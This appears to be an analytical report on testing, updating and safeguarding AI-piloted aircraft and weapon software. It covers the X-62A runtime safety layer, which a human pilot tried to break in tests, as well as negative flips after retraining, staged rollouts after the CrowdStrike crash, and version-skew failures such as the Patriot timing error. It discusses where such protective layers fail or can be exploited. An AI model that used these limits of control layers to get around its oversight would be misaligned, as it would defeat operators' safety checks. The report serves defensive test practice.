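The weight of the backup manoeuvre is exp(−βh), where h is the margin, and it reaches 1 when the margin falls to zero. The number β determines how early the layer starts to intervene. The table shows the result with h in seconds and β set to 0.2, a value chosen for illustration.

| Safety margin | Weight of the pilot's commands | Weight of the backup manoeuvre |
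|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 95% | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 63% | 37% |
| 1 second | 18% | 82% |
| None left | 0% | 100% |

As long as the margin is positive, the aircraft has a safe way out. When the margin runs out, the layer takes over completely, so the pilot can't break the limit even deliberately. The layer works without information about how the pilot chooses commands, which makes it suitable for supervising a neural network that nobody fully understands.

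In the X-62A flights, a human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence (a boundary on the map) and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. The layer passed all 14 tests over five flights, although the aircraft exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because the layer used too simple a model of how the aircraft responds to commands.

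Fourteen successes alone would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance therefore comes from a mathematical proof, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The proof also assumes that the pilot's commands don't jump when the aircraft's position or motion changes slightly. Many neural networks satisfy this condition, but an update that added a hard switch between two manoeuvres might violate it.

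If engineers retrain the AI and change nothing the layer relies on, they don't have to repeat all the layer's tests, but they do need to check that the new AI still connects to the layer correctly. If they fit a heavier missile that makes the aircraft turn more slowly, the predicted backup turn will be wrong, and they will have to test the layer again even if the AI hasn't changed.

The AI still needs tests of its own. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not exempt software behind a protective layer from retesting. The layer can also affect how the AI performs. Near the altitude limits, the X-62A bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. An agent trained without the layer would not have encountered the way the aircraft responds to commands with it, so developers should include the layer in the simulator.

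### What the protective layer can't guarantee

Keeping a safe distance from other aircraft is harder than staying above a fixed altitude. Guardrails didn't attempt it in 2024, and Singletary and colleagues list it as future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar layer on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. The aircraft started out heading towards another one, and the layer had to steer it away.

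The layer can guarantee separation only under assumptions about how the other aircraft can move. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a proposed formation flight, required protection only for "reasonable" speeds, turns and altitudes of the lead aircraft. An enemy pilot may not stay within those limits. Two friendly drones may also lose separation if each one's layer predicts that the other will fly straight and both turn the same way. Testers therefore need to try the layers together, even if each has passed its own tests.

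A limit can also give the enemy an advantage. If an AI pilot never goes below 5,000 feet, a human opponent can escape by diving to 4,000, even when the layer enforcing the limit works exactly as designed. Finding such weaknesses takes practice fights, preferably against opponents who adapt to the AI.

The layer mostly can't check the choice of target. It can enforce rules about things it can measure reliably, for example by blocking a missile launch outside an agreed area or without an operator's consent. But it can't guarantee that the aircraft ahead is a bomber and not an airliner. To check that, it would need its own recogniser, which would probably be another learned model with the same weaknesses. If the AI mistakes an airliner for a bomber inside the agreed area and the operator trusts it, the airliner could be shot down without breaking any of the layer's limits.

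### New mistakes in a more accurate model

Suppose engineers retrain a target recogniser and its accuracy on 1,000 test images rises from 90% to 92%. The table compares the two versions image by image.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 50 of the old version's mistakes but makes 30 that the old one didn't, which are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of images to get the negative flip rate, which is 3% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides that rate by the new version's error rate, 8%, to get the negative flip impact. The result is 37.5%, so the update introduced more than a third of the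 new version's mistakes.

If accuracy on 1,000 images rises from 90% to 92%, the new version could have failed on anywhere from none to 80 of the images the old version got right (negative flips). Testers therefore have to run both versions on the same images and keep every individual result. This also makes it easier to confirm a real improvement. A gain of 50 images against a loss of 30 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference between 90% and 92% on two separate sets of 1,000 images wouldn't be.

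It also matters which kinds of images flip. If the test set included 40 pictures of airliners, the old version recognised 38 of them, and all 30 flips were among those 38, the new version would recognise at most 10 airliners, even though its overall accuracy had improved. Testers also cannot save time by rechecking only the images that the old version classified with low confidence. Ricci and colleagues note that some flips affect images that a model classified with high confidence, for instance because it relied on a misleading pattern in the training pictures.

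Developers have several ways to reduce negative flips besides the margin-preserving training that Ricci and colleagues devised. A common one is distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining on old and new data together still caused many flips, and proposed blending the internal values of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other approaches, including training under a cap on the flip rate and keeping the old model to help choose each answer. A new model that stays close to the old one may also repeat mistakes that the update was supposed to correct.

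The 2026 paper's method lets a model decline to answer, and uses a separate set of images to limit how many correct answers the model gives up. Similarly, a weapon could run both the old and new models and attack only when they agree. On the 1,000 images, it would act on 870 correct answers and at most 50 wrong ones, compared with 80 wrong ones for the new model alone. But it would fail to act on 50 images that the new model got right. That may be worthwhile when a mistake could kill civilians, but the weapon would need enough computing power to run both models.

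An AI pilot can't decline to act in the middle of a dogfight, because the aircraft keeps moving. It is also harder to tell when an update has made such an agent worse, because there is no correct label for a turn to check against. Testers could start the old and new agents from the same positions and count the positions from which the old one won and the new one lost. But chance would produce some of these reversals. If two identical agents each independently have a 90% chance of winning from every position, one fight each from 1,000 positions would produce about 90 reversals. Testers should first run the old agent twice to see how many reversals occur without an update, then repeat the fights from any position where the new agent seems to do worse.

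### Swapping the AI on an uncrewed aircraft

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argued that the X-62A was too slow and expensive to support plans for more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. It also noted that the tests had left out real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents.

The X-62A team has since added a real infrared sensor. In April 2026, AI agents used its live data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The team also installed an outside developer's agent and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Ground testing for this work took up to three months, so the quick turnaround between agents doesn't extend to new equipment. In July,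 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet.

The Air Force is now applying the same separation of software to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that will fly alongside crewed ones. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, each aircraft has flight autonomy software, which keeps it flying safely, and mission autonomy software, which acts as the pilot. A standard interface connects the two, so in principle any company's mission software can run on any of the aircraft. In June 2026, the Air Force awarded separate contracts for aircraft and mission software, an approach it called "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

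On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched mission software in mid-air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Shield AI's Hivemind completed a series of planned tests, then Anduril's Lattice took over and repeated them before the aircraft landed. The flight software stays in place during a swap, so frequent updates shouldn't put the aircraft's basic safety at risk.

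Public accounts describe the main stages of clearing new mission software, but not the standard it must meet. Developers build the software with a shared kit, and the aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for connecting it to the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Hivemind then went through system-level testing on the YFQ-44A before flying on it, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reported. Slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center list "tailored airworthiness" and "risk tolerant flight test" among the programme's practices. These phrases suggest the Air Force will accept more risk when nobody is on board, but they don't specify which tests an updated version can skip.

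An uncrewed fighter has no safety pilot, so its flight software needs more thorough testing than it would on a crewed aircraft, especially if the Air Force relies on that software to justify swapping the AI pilot quickly.

Clearing the software to fly is also easier than clearing it to fight. If Hivemind and Lattice complete the same planned tests, testers learn that both work with the aircraft and can follow instructions, but not whether both would pick the same target or stay out of a crewed fighter's way. The February swap took place between two sets of tests, which is an easy moment for a handover. If an operator has told the outgoing software to leave a particular aircraft alone, the incoming software needs that instruction too, and testers can check that it arrives only by making the swap partway through a mission.

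The programme has been moving towards such conditions. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that an exercise called Emerald Flag would test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Much of what that firing showed about releasing a missile safely should still hold after the mission software changes. But the new software would need its own tests of when it requests permission to fire and at what, with airliners and friendly aircraft among the possible targets.

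## Staged rollout and rollback: the CrowdStrike failure

The X-62A team changes the software of one aircraft at a time, whereas an army may update thousands of drones on the same night. Software companies limit the spread of a faulty update with a staged rollout, in which they release it to a small canary group first, and to everyone else only if that group shows no fault. The American security company CrowdStrike released its program code this way but sent its data files to all customers at once, and in July 2024 one of those files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A staged rollout would almost certainly have kept that number small, but it would protect an army's drones much less reliably.

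### The faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. The company tested new program code, installed it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and only then offered it to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

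CrowdStrike was less cautious with data files, which list patterns of suspicious activity for the sensor to look for. The company wanted to send them out as fast as attackers changed their methods, much as the US Air Force does with mission data. An automated checker examined each new entry, and CrowdStrike then released it to all customers.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to spot attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each entry in the data file could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every entry accepted any value for the 21st piece.

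On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more entries, one of which required a particular value in the 21st item of a list. The list had only 20 items, so when the sensor tried to read the 21st, it reached invalid memory and crashed. Because the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, Windows crashed too. The table shows why earlier checks had missed the mismatch.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
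|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases during development | All of them accepted any value for the 21st item |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test entry accepted any value |
| Four entries released in March and April | None of them used the 21st item |
| Automated check of the July entries | The checker assumed that the program supplied 21 items |

Each new sensor version also goes through Microsoft's certification tests, but with the data files current at the time. The tests of version 7.11 therefore couldn't show how it would handle a file written almost five months later.

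CrowdStrike trusted the July entries partly because the four earlier ones had worked. But those four didn't use the faulty part of the program, so more entries like them wouldn't have exposed the fault either. A run of successful updates is good evidence about the next update only if that update relies on the same parts of the program.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline during that time weren't affected, but withdrawing the file didn't repair those that had already crashed. It took ten days for the number of sensors online to return to about 99% of its level before the update. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Customers who had stayed a version or two behind as a precaution probably gained nothing, because the file crashed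 sensor version 7.11 and everything newer.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of items and stopped the program from reading past the end of the list. Its build tools now compare the two counts, and new tests require a particular value for each item in turn. The company also began testing every new entry, whereas before it had stress-tested one sample entry of each type and relied on the automated checker for the rest. Loading the July file on a single Windows computer would have revealed the fault.

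These changes guard against faults like this one. CrowdStrike also introduced a staged rollout, which can catch faults that nobody has thought to test for. New entries now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. But customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack.

### How a staged rollout catches a fault

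Before the release, developers choose health signals, measurements that would reveal trouble. CrowdStrike's include crashes, sudden increases in false alarms and slow computers. The canary group then runs the update for a set time. If a signal crosses a limit, the release system can automatically halt the rollout and return the group to the previous version (a rollback). Otherwise the update goes to a larger group and the wait starts again. Developers should set the limits in advance, because a team eager to release can usually find a harmless explanation for a bad result.

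Ten canary computers would have been plenty to catch CrowdStrike's fault, because a computer that had loaded the file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a relevant message. Occasional faults are harder to catch. If a fault appears in 1% of drone flights, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent flights is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three fault rates.

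| Share of flights with the fault | 50 canary flights | 300 canary flights | 3,000 canary flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

Crews also have to recognise the fault. If they recognise it only one time in five, 300 flights give them a 45% chance of finding a fault that occurs on 1% of flights, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 flights.

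Larger canary groups also take longer or expose more people. A unit that flies 20 drones a day needs 15 days for 300 flights. If the enemy makes a relevant change every four weeks on average, it has a 41% chance of making one before the unit finishes. Fifteen units could finish in a day, but all fifteen would rely on an update that might be faulty.

The most obvious health signal for attack drones is the share that fail to reach their targets, and it varies a lot by chance. Suppose 30% normally fail, and an army halts a rollout if at least 21 of 50 canary drones fail. A harmless update would trigger the halt about 5% of the time. An update that raised the failure rate to 50% would trigger it 90% of the time, but one that raised the rate to 40% would trigger it only 44% of the time.

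A day of unusually heavy jamming could also trigger the halt. The unit can guard against this by continuing to fly the old version alongside the new one and assigning the versions to drones at random. Both versions then face the same jamming, so a difference in their results is more likely to come from the software.

### Canary drones at the front

A canary group that fights in one sector tests the update only against the enemy equipment in that sector. Suppose a front has ten sectors, one of which has a new jammer, and an update fails in 10% of flights against that jammer but never elsewhere. If flights are spread evenly along the front, the average failure rate is 1%. At that rate, 300 flights would have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But if all 300 canary flights take place in one randomly chosen sector, the chance is only about 10%, because nine of the ten sectors don't have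 the jammer. With 30 flights in each sector, the chance is 96%. An army should therefore spread its canary drones along the front, although more enemy units will then see the new version.

Drones also send back less evidence than computers. A crashed computer stops contacting CrowdStrike, so the company could measure the recovery by counting the sensors online. Engineers could also examine a record of the computer's memory at the moment of the crash. Attack drones rarely leave such records, so bomber and reconnaissance drones that come back make better canaries, provided they run the same software.

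Many computers avoided the faulty file because they were offline, but being offline can make a fault in drones last longer. If a unit loads a bad version and then packs its drones in crates, a recall sent over the network won't reach them, so somebody has to find the crates. Even a well-run staged rollout leaves a fleet running different versions for a while.

The enemy may also capture a canary drone and study the new version before most units have it. In October 2025, a Ukrainian defence official confirmed that Ukrainian forces had recovered and examined a Russian Geran drone fitted with a civilian camera and a radio modem, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In January 2026, Russian developers added explosives to some of their cheap Molniya drones to destroy the onboard satellite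 terminals if Ukrainians brought the drones down.

Early exposure doesn't always lead to a quick countermeasure. A Ukrainian military observer dated the first of these satellite-linked Molniya drones to early November 2025, but the network-wide countermeasure came only in February, after Russia had begun using such drones on a large scale. Hardware bolted to a drone is also easier for an enemy to notice than a new channel-hopping rule, which might stay hidden through a short trial.

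Staged rollout has a worse problem when a weapon selects its own targets, because civilians near the first drones to receive an update can't opt out of the test as CrowdStrike's customers can. If the update makes a drone mistake buses for missile launchers, the army may discover the fault when the drone attacks a bus.

A safer first stage is to run the new recogniser in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have attacked while an operator makes the decisions. Engineers can then check whether it would have attacked any buses. This works only if the drone returns or transmits its records, and it can't show how the enemy would react to the new behaviour, because the drone doesn't act on the recogniser's choices. The army can still count many of the recogniser's mistakes before any of them kill people.

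A staged rollout would have worked well for the Russian firmware that disabled the motor stop. Any pilot who tried to stop the motors on the ground would have encountered the fault, so a few crews could have found it within a day or two. A crew member might still have been hurt, and the developers would have needed to delay the wider release until those crews reported.

### Rolling back to a version the enemy has beaten

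CrowdStrike could withdraw its new entries with little loss, because they were only meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques. A military can lose much more by rolling back a weapon's software. Returning to the earlier Russian firmware would have restored the pilots' stop command, but it would also have let Ukrainian teams crash the drones by forging that command.

The old version's last known performance is a poor guide to whether a unit should roll back. Suppose the old version reached its target in 70% of flights last month, and a fault holds the new one to 60%. If the enemy has since updated its jammers and the old version would now succeed in only 35% of flights, the unit should keep the faulty version. To know the old version's current success rate, testers have to keep flying it against current jammers after most units have stopped using it, which few programmes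 will want to pay for.

If the fault endangers civilians or the crew, the army can instead ground the drones, or switch off only the faulty function if engineers have built and tested a switch for it. A switch for each new function is often better than a full rollback because the unit keeps the other improvements.

The US Department of Defense's software testing manual requires operational testers to judge how well rollback procedures work. Engineers carry out the rollback during developmental testing, and operational testers then validate it under realistic conditions, which should include enemy interference. A tester could reasonably read this as requiring the restored version to be flown against current jammers. But the manual defines rollback only as a return to an earlier version after problems with a later one, so a programme could also pass by showing that the old software loads and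 runs. Testers must confirm that "any" rollback procedure works, so this duty doesn't apply if a programme has none.

The Department of War's September 2026 instruction on software requires the military services to test their software against resilience requirements that cover "rollback/recovery mechanisms". This makes it harder for a programme to have no rollback mechanism, but because of the slash, it's not entirely clear whether one that merely restarts the current version would be enough. Unlike the testing manual, the instruction expressly covers firmware, so it should apply to the program that runs a drone's motors. Its list of minimum requirements doesn't include staged rollout.

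### SpaceX's block on Russian terminals

Rolling out a countermeasure in stages can also give up surprise. In early February 2026, the American company SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, its satellite internet service, across Ukraine within days. Russian units had been attaching Starlink terminals to cheap drones, which let pilots strike moving vehicles as far as 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Blocking access one region at a time would have given Russian forces longer to prepare.

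SpaceX began by setting a speed limit for terminals. The Jamestown Foundation puts the limit at 75 kilometres per hour, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts it at 90. Jamestown explains that Russian drones fly faster than Ukrainian ones. But speed is a crude way to tell who is using a terminal, because cars also exceed both limits. Ukrainian users soon reported that the system was flagging their terminals for moving too fast, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. Serhii Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, called the restrictions a temporary emergency measure.

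The next step was a whitelist of approved terminals. On 2 February, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that only registered terminals would work in Ukraine. Users could register through a military platform or a civilian government portal. By 5 February, the first batch of approved terminals was working and SpaceX had blocked Russian terminals. Officials updated the list once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*, so a unit that registered late might have waited most of a day to connect.

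The side effects on Ukrainian forces seem to have been small. IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* reported Beskrestnov as saying that units had trouble only where they hadn't registered their terminals in time. He also said that the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. Russian military bloggers, who had a reason to exaggerate the problems, claimed that the interruptions affected both sides. Beskrestnov was responsible for the matter, so he had a reason to play them down.

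Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reports that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell sharply on 4 February and then averaged 25 to 30% of its earlier level. The article suggests that Russia had failed to get around the block, which is plausible. But the figure is a poor measure of whether friendly users still had service, because a disconnected Russian drone unit and a Ukrainian unit that forgot to register would both appear as missing traffic.

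In a short shadow-mode trial, SpaceX could have listed the terminals it planned to block, without yet blocking them, and Ukrainian officials could have checked the list for their own units. The delay would have meant a few more days of Russian strikes. It would have sacrificed little surprise, since the public registration drive had already warned Russian forces. Whether the trial would have been worth the delay depends on how many Ukrainian units lost their connection in the first days.

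The block also changed which threats Ukrainian defences needed testing against. Around Zaporizhzhia, Russian forces launched fewer FPV drones but more glide bombs. The Institute for the Study of War expected them to need at least six months to recreate some of what they had achieved with Starlink.

### When the exemption failed

Ukraine's own fast drones depended on an exemption from the speed limit, which didn't apply to their special accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On the night of 14 October 2026, these drones began losing their connections too. The cutoff speed ranged from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the unit and the type of drone, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) reported that the change disrupted several missions.

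Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that terminals were working again at up to 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) gives a different sequence, in which the limit was 160 on the first day, fell to between 60 and 80 on the second and rose again on the third. The accounts may differ because units saw different limits on the same day.

The cause is also disputed. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

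Whatever the cause, a drone that had kept its connection at 120 kilometres per hour in a test on 13 October might have lost it the next day, although neither its software nor the enemy's equipment had changed. A test result therefore depends on the network that connects the drone to its pilot, as well as on the drone's software and the enemy's equipment. Ukrainian units couldn't roll back the change because it wasn't on their drones.

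They could at least have detected it with a test that takes a few minutes. Each morning, a unit can fly one drone at increasing speeds until the connection drops. It should use one of its own drones because the speed at which the connection dropped varied between units. The unit also needs to know in advance what each type of drone does after losing its connection at full speed with a warhead on board.

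## Fleets that run several software versions at once

While an update is spreading through a fleet, some drones run the new software and others still run the old, which engineers call version skew. Two drones running different versions can fail together even if each version passed its own tests, because nobody tested the combination. A mixture of old and new code caused a $460 million trading loss in 2012 and probably contributed to the failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 people in 1991. Weapons have also attacked or collided with their own side in recent years, but the published explanations are faulty identification, poor communication and human error rather than version skew.

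### How the versions pile up

An army can't update every weapon at once. Some drones are in the air or out of contact, and some belong to units that would rather keep a version they trust. Staged rollouts deliberately update some weapons before others, and in Ukraine competing firmware builds add to the number of versions in use.

Differences in hardware can keep a fleet on several software versions for years. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radars, computers and missiles. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Navy now plans six deliveries of one generation of the software, from Baseline 9.2.0 to Baseline 9.3. Ships with the newer SPY-6 radar need another generation, Baseline 10, which has a different design. The Navy received the first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 and expects to finish operational tests in fiscal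 year 2028.

Testing also lags behind the deliveries. In March 2025, Navy testers were trying out Baseline 9.2.1 on the cruiser USS Chosin. That same month, DOT&E published an early fielding report on Baseline 9.2.3, which is two deliveries newer. In the cruiser's exercises, it tracked targets with the destroyer USS Mustin over Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network for sharing radar data between ships. The exercises revealed problems in both Aegis and the network. DOT&E doesn't attribute them to a mixture of versions, but testing a ship alone can't reveal a fault in how two ships share radar data.

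### Counting the combinations

A fleet with k software versions has k pairings in which both drones run the same version and k(k − 1)/2 in which they run different ones, for a total of k(k + 1)/2. The enemy's equipment also affects how the drones behave, so testers have to multiply that total by the number of enemy versions in use.

| Own versions | Pairings | Combinations with four enemy versions |
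|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 6 | 21 | 84 |
| 10 | 55 | 220 |

A team that makes ten flights a day would need 168 days to fly each of the 84 combinations 20 times, and even 20 flights are too few to rule out a rare fault. A seventh version would add 28 combinations, and retiring one of the six would remove 24.

The formula assumes that both drones do the same job. If one finds targets and the other attacks them, running the old version on the finder and the new one on the attacker needs a separate test from the reverse, so six versions give 36 pairings. Three drones doing the same job can combine six versions in 56 ways.

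A group of 12 drones, two for each of six software versions, contains all 21 pairings, so testers could cover each of the four enemy versions once in four flights. But drones at opposite ends of the group may never react to each other, and if two collide, engineers have to work out whether the combination of versions caused it. A laboratory can try more combinations by linking the real computers of several weapons through a simulated network and running the same scripted attack on all of them. These tests usually give operators little to do, so they reveal less about mistakes people make.

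Some combinations of versions also matter far more than others. If 70% of a fleet runs the newest version, 20% the one before and 10% an older one, two drones chosen at random will run different versions 46% of the time. The newest version will be paired with the previous one in 28% of cases, and both drones will run the oldest version in only 1%. Testers with little time should start with the common pairs, unless a rare one could do unusual harm.

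Large groups mix versions even when an update is nearly complete. With 95% of the drones updated, a random group of ten still has a 40% chance of including at least one with the old software.

### A partial correction in the Patriot system

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO, in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

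When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the system's computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each converted time was about one part in a million too small. The table gives GAO's figures for the effect.

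| Hours since start-up | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

A slow clock alone shouldn't have caused this, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel argued in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* a few months after GAO's report. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the recorded times of both pulses are too small by nearly the same amount, the errors nearly cancel. After 100 hours, the system would still have measured a one-second gap between pulses to within about a millionth of a second.

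Skeel learned that engineers had added a more accurate routine for converting time when they adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the engineers hadn't inserted it in all of them. If Skeel is right, this partial correction did more harm than no correction would have, because the computer could subtract a time converted the old way from one converted the new way. After 100 hours, it would have measured a one-second gap as 1.34 seconds and looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its real position.

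Skeel's account is probably correct, although he doesn't name his sources and GAO's report doesn't mention a partial correction. He shows arithmetically that GAO's explanation is incomplete, and mixing the two routines would produce an error of exactly the size that GAO reported.

The Patriot's old and new code were in one program, but the same mistake can occur between two drones running different versions. If they exchange the position of a truck moving at 20 metres per second and their clocks differ by a third of a second, their positions for it will differ by about seven metres, roughly the length of a vehicle. In a convoy, that could be enough for a drone to attack the wrong vehicle.

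A short test would not have exposed the Patriot fault, because after an hour the range gate had moved by only seven metres. The Army modified the software six times during the war, and crews had to shut the system down for at least an hour or two to install each modification. Restarting reset the clock to zero, so the system would have been at its most accurate in a test straight after installation. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that build up over time.

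Army officials had received a warning on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours of running. The Israelis had connected data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do because they feared a recorder could shut the system down. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud attack, partly because the Army had to arrange wartime transport.

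Crews could have removed the error in the meantime by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift to about 20% and left a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times", but didn't say how long that was, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. While a fleet waits for a correction, units with the old version need instructions they can follow, such as a maximum number of hours between restarts.

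### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In July 2012, Knight began updating this program on its eight servers so that customers could join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

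The update replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight's programmers reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker in each order, to switch on the new code. A technician then failed to install the update on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. An order with the flag set to "yes" triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

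Power Peg had also been broken for seven years. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which nobody was using.

On 1 August 2012, the eighth server kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. From 212 customer orders, it and other servers made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. A staged rollout can test a function only if the early group uses it. Knight had installed the update in stages from 27 July, but the exchange's scheme didn't start until 1 August, so the new code had little chance to fail during the earlier stages.

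While trading continued, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made matters worse, because the incoming orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. All eight servers now ran the same version, but it was the wrong version for the incoming orders. An army could make a similar mistake if it rolled back the software on its drones but not on the control stations that send them commands. If a command number meant "search this area" in the old software and means "return to base" in the new, an operator trying to recall a drone could send it looking for targets.

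Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that acting on the emails, or having a second person check the installation, could have prevented the loss. It also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the program with those that entered it. A weapon could carry a similar safeguard that counts the attacks an operator has authorised and blocks any beyond that number, whichever version of the targeting software it runs.

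### The USS Gettysburg and the friendly jets

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group attacking the ships that night.

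Two systems should have prevented the mistake. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends an aircraft a coded signal and checks for a coded reply, and Link 16 is a data link through which ships and aircraft report their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Navy investigators as finding that both had been unreliable. For example, the IFF display sometimes showed old information and sometimes failed to match replies with the radar tracks that ships share over CEC. Testing IFF or CEC alone could miss the matching fault, because it concerns how the two systems combine their information.

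Link 16 had also stopped working from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the cruiser fired, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that both identification systems were working.

That false belief made a missing reply seem like stronger evidence of an enemy than it was. In an invented example, equal numbers of friendly jets and enemy missiles approach a ship. If IFF misses 1% of the jets, a contact that doesn't reply has only a 1% chance of being friendly. If a fault makes IFF miss 30% of the jets, that chance rises to 23%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still think the risk of hitting a friendly jet is 1%.

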